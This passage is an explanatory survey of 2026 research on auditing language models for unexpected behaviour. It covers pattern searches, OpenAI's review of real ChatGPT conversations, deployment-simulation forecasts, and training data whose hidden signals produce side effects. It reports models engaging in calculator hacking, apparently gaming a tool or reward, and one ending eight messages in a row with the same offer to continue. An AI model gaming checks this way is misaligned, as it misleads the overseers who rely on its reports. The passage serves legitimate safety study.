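*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger search that found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. One model switched to Russian when asked in English about a moral dilemma on a lifeboat. This search also needed a target and a detailed set of questions for the judge. When the questions left gaps, the search could return false positives. For instance, an early judge for advice on self-harm counted putting ice on skin as harmful.

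OpenAI has published two methods that rely less on knowing what to look for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and determine whether ChatGPT had caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, for eight turns in a row. Each message was fine by itself, so checking each one separately would have missed the repetition.

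This method might have caught the goblins by March 2026, when they were annoying people, but probably not while users still found them charming. Sheahan reports that the judges thought GPT-5.1's conversation flowed better than GPT-5's. The published comparison does not mention goblins or the overfamiliar manner that users had complained about two months earlier.

The other method replays real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Both models answer the same messages, so a change in what users ask about can't affect the result, as it could in OpenAI's first goblin count. The researchers found that such a check would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's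 release.

The method's forecasts can be badly wrong, though. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. A sample of one million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Williams and colleagues report that their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, even though users were complaining about that model's goblins. The audit probably did not count a whimsical metaphor as misbehaviour. A broader audit could ask a language model to describe any consistent difference between two models' answers to the same messages, whether or not it looked like a fault. This would turn up many harmless differences, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

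Catching a trait before training is harder, because the data may contain no sign of it. In one dataset that Ye and colleagues built, the answers to everyday questions show no distress, yet a model trained on them apologizes repeatedly when criticized. For 20% of their datasets, none of the three language models they used as auditors picked the intended side effect from a list. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes estimating such effects from the data and the untrained model, on the grounds that neither people nor leading models can reliably spot the hidden signals by reading.

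The side effects in the collection that were hardest to predict also appeared less consistently across models. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset. Of the datasets whose effects the auditors had predicted, 84% produced those effects in all five models, compared with 53% of the datasets whose effects no auditor had predicted.
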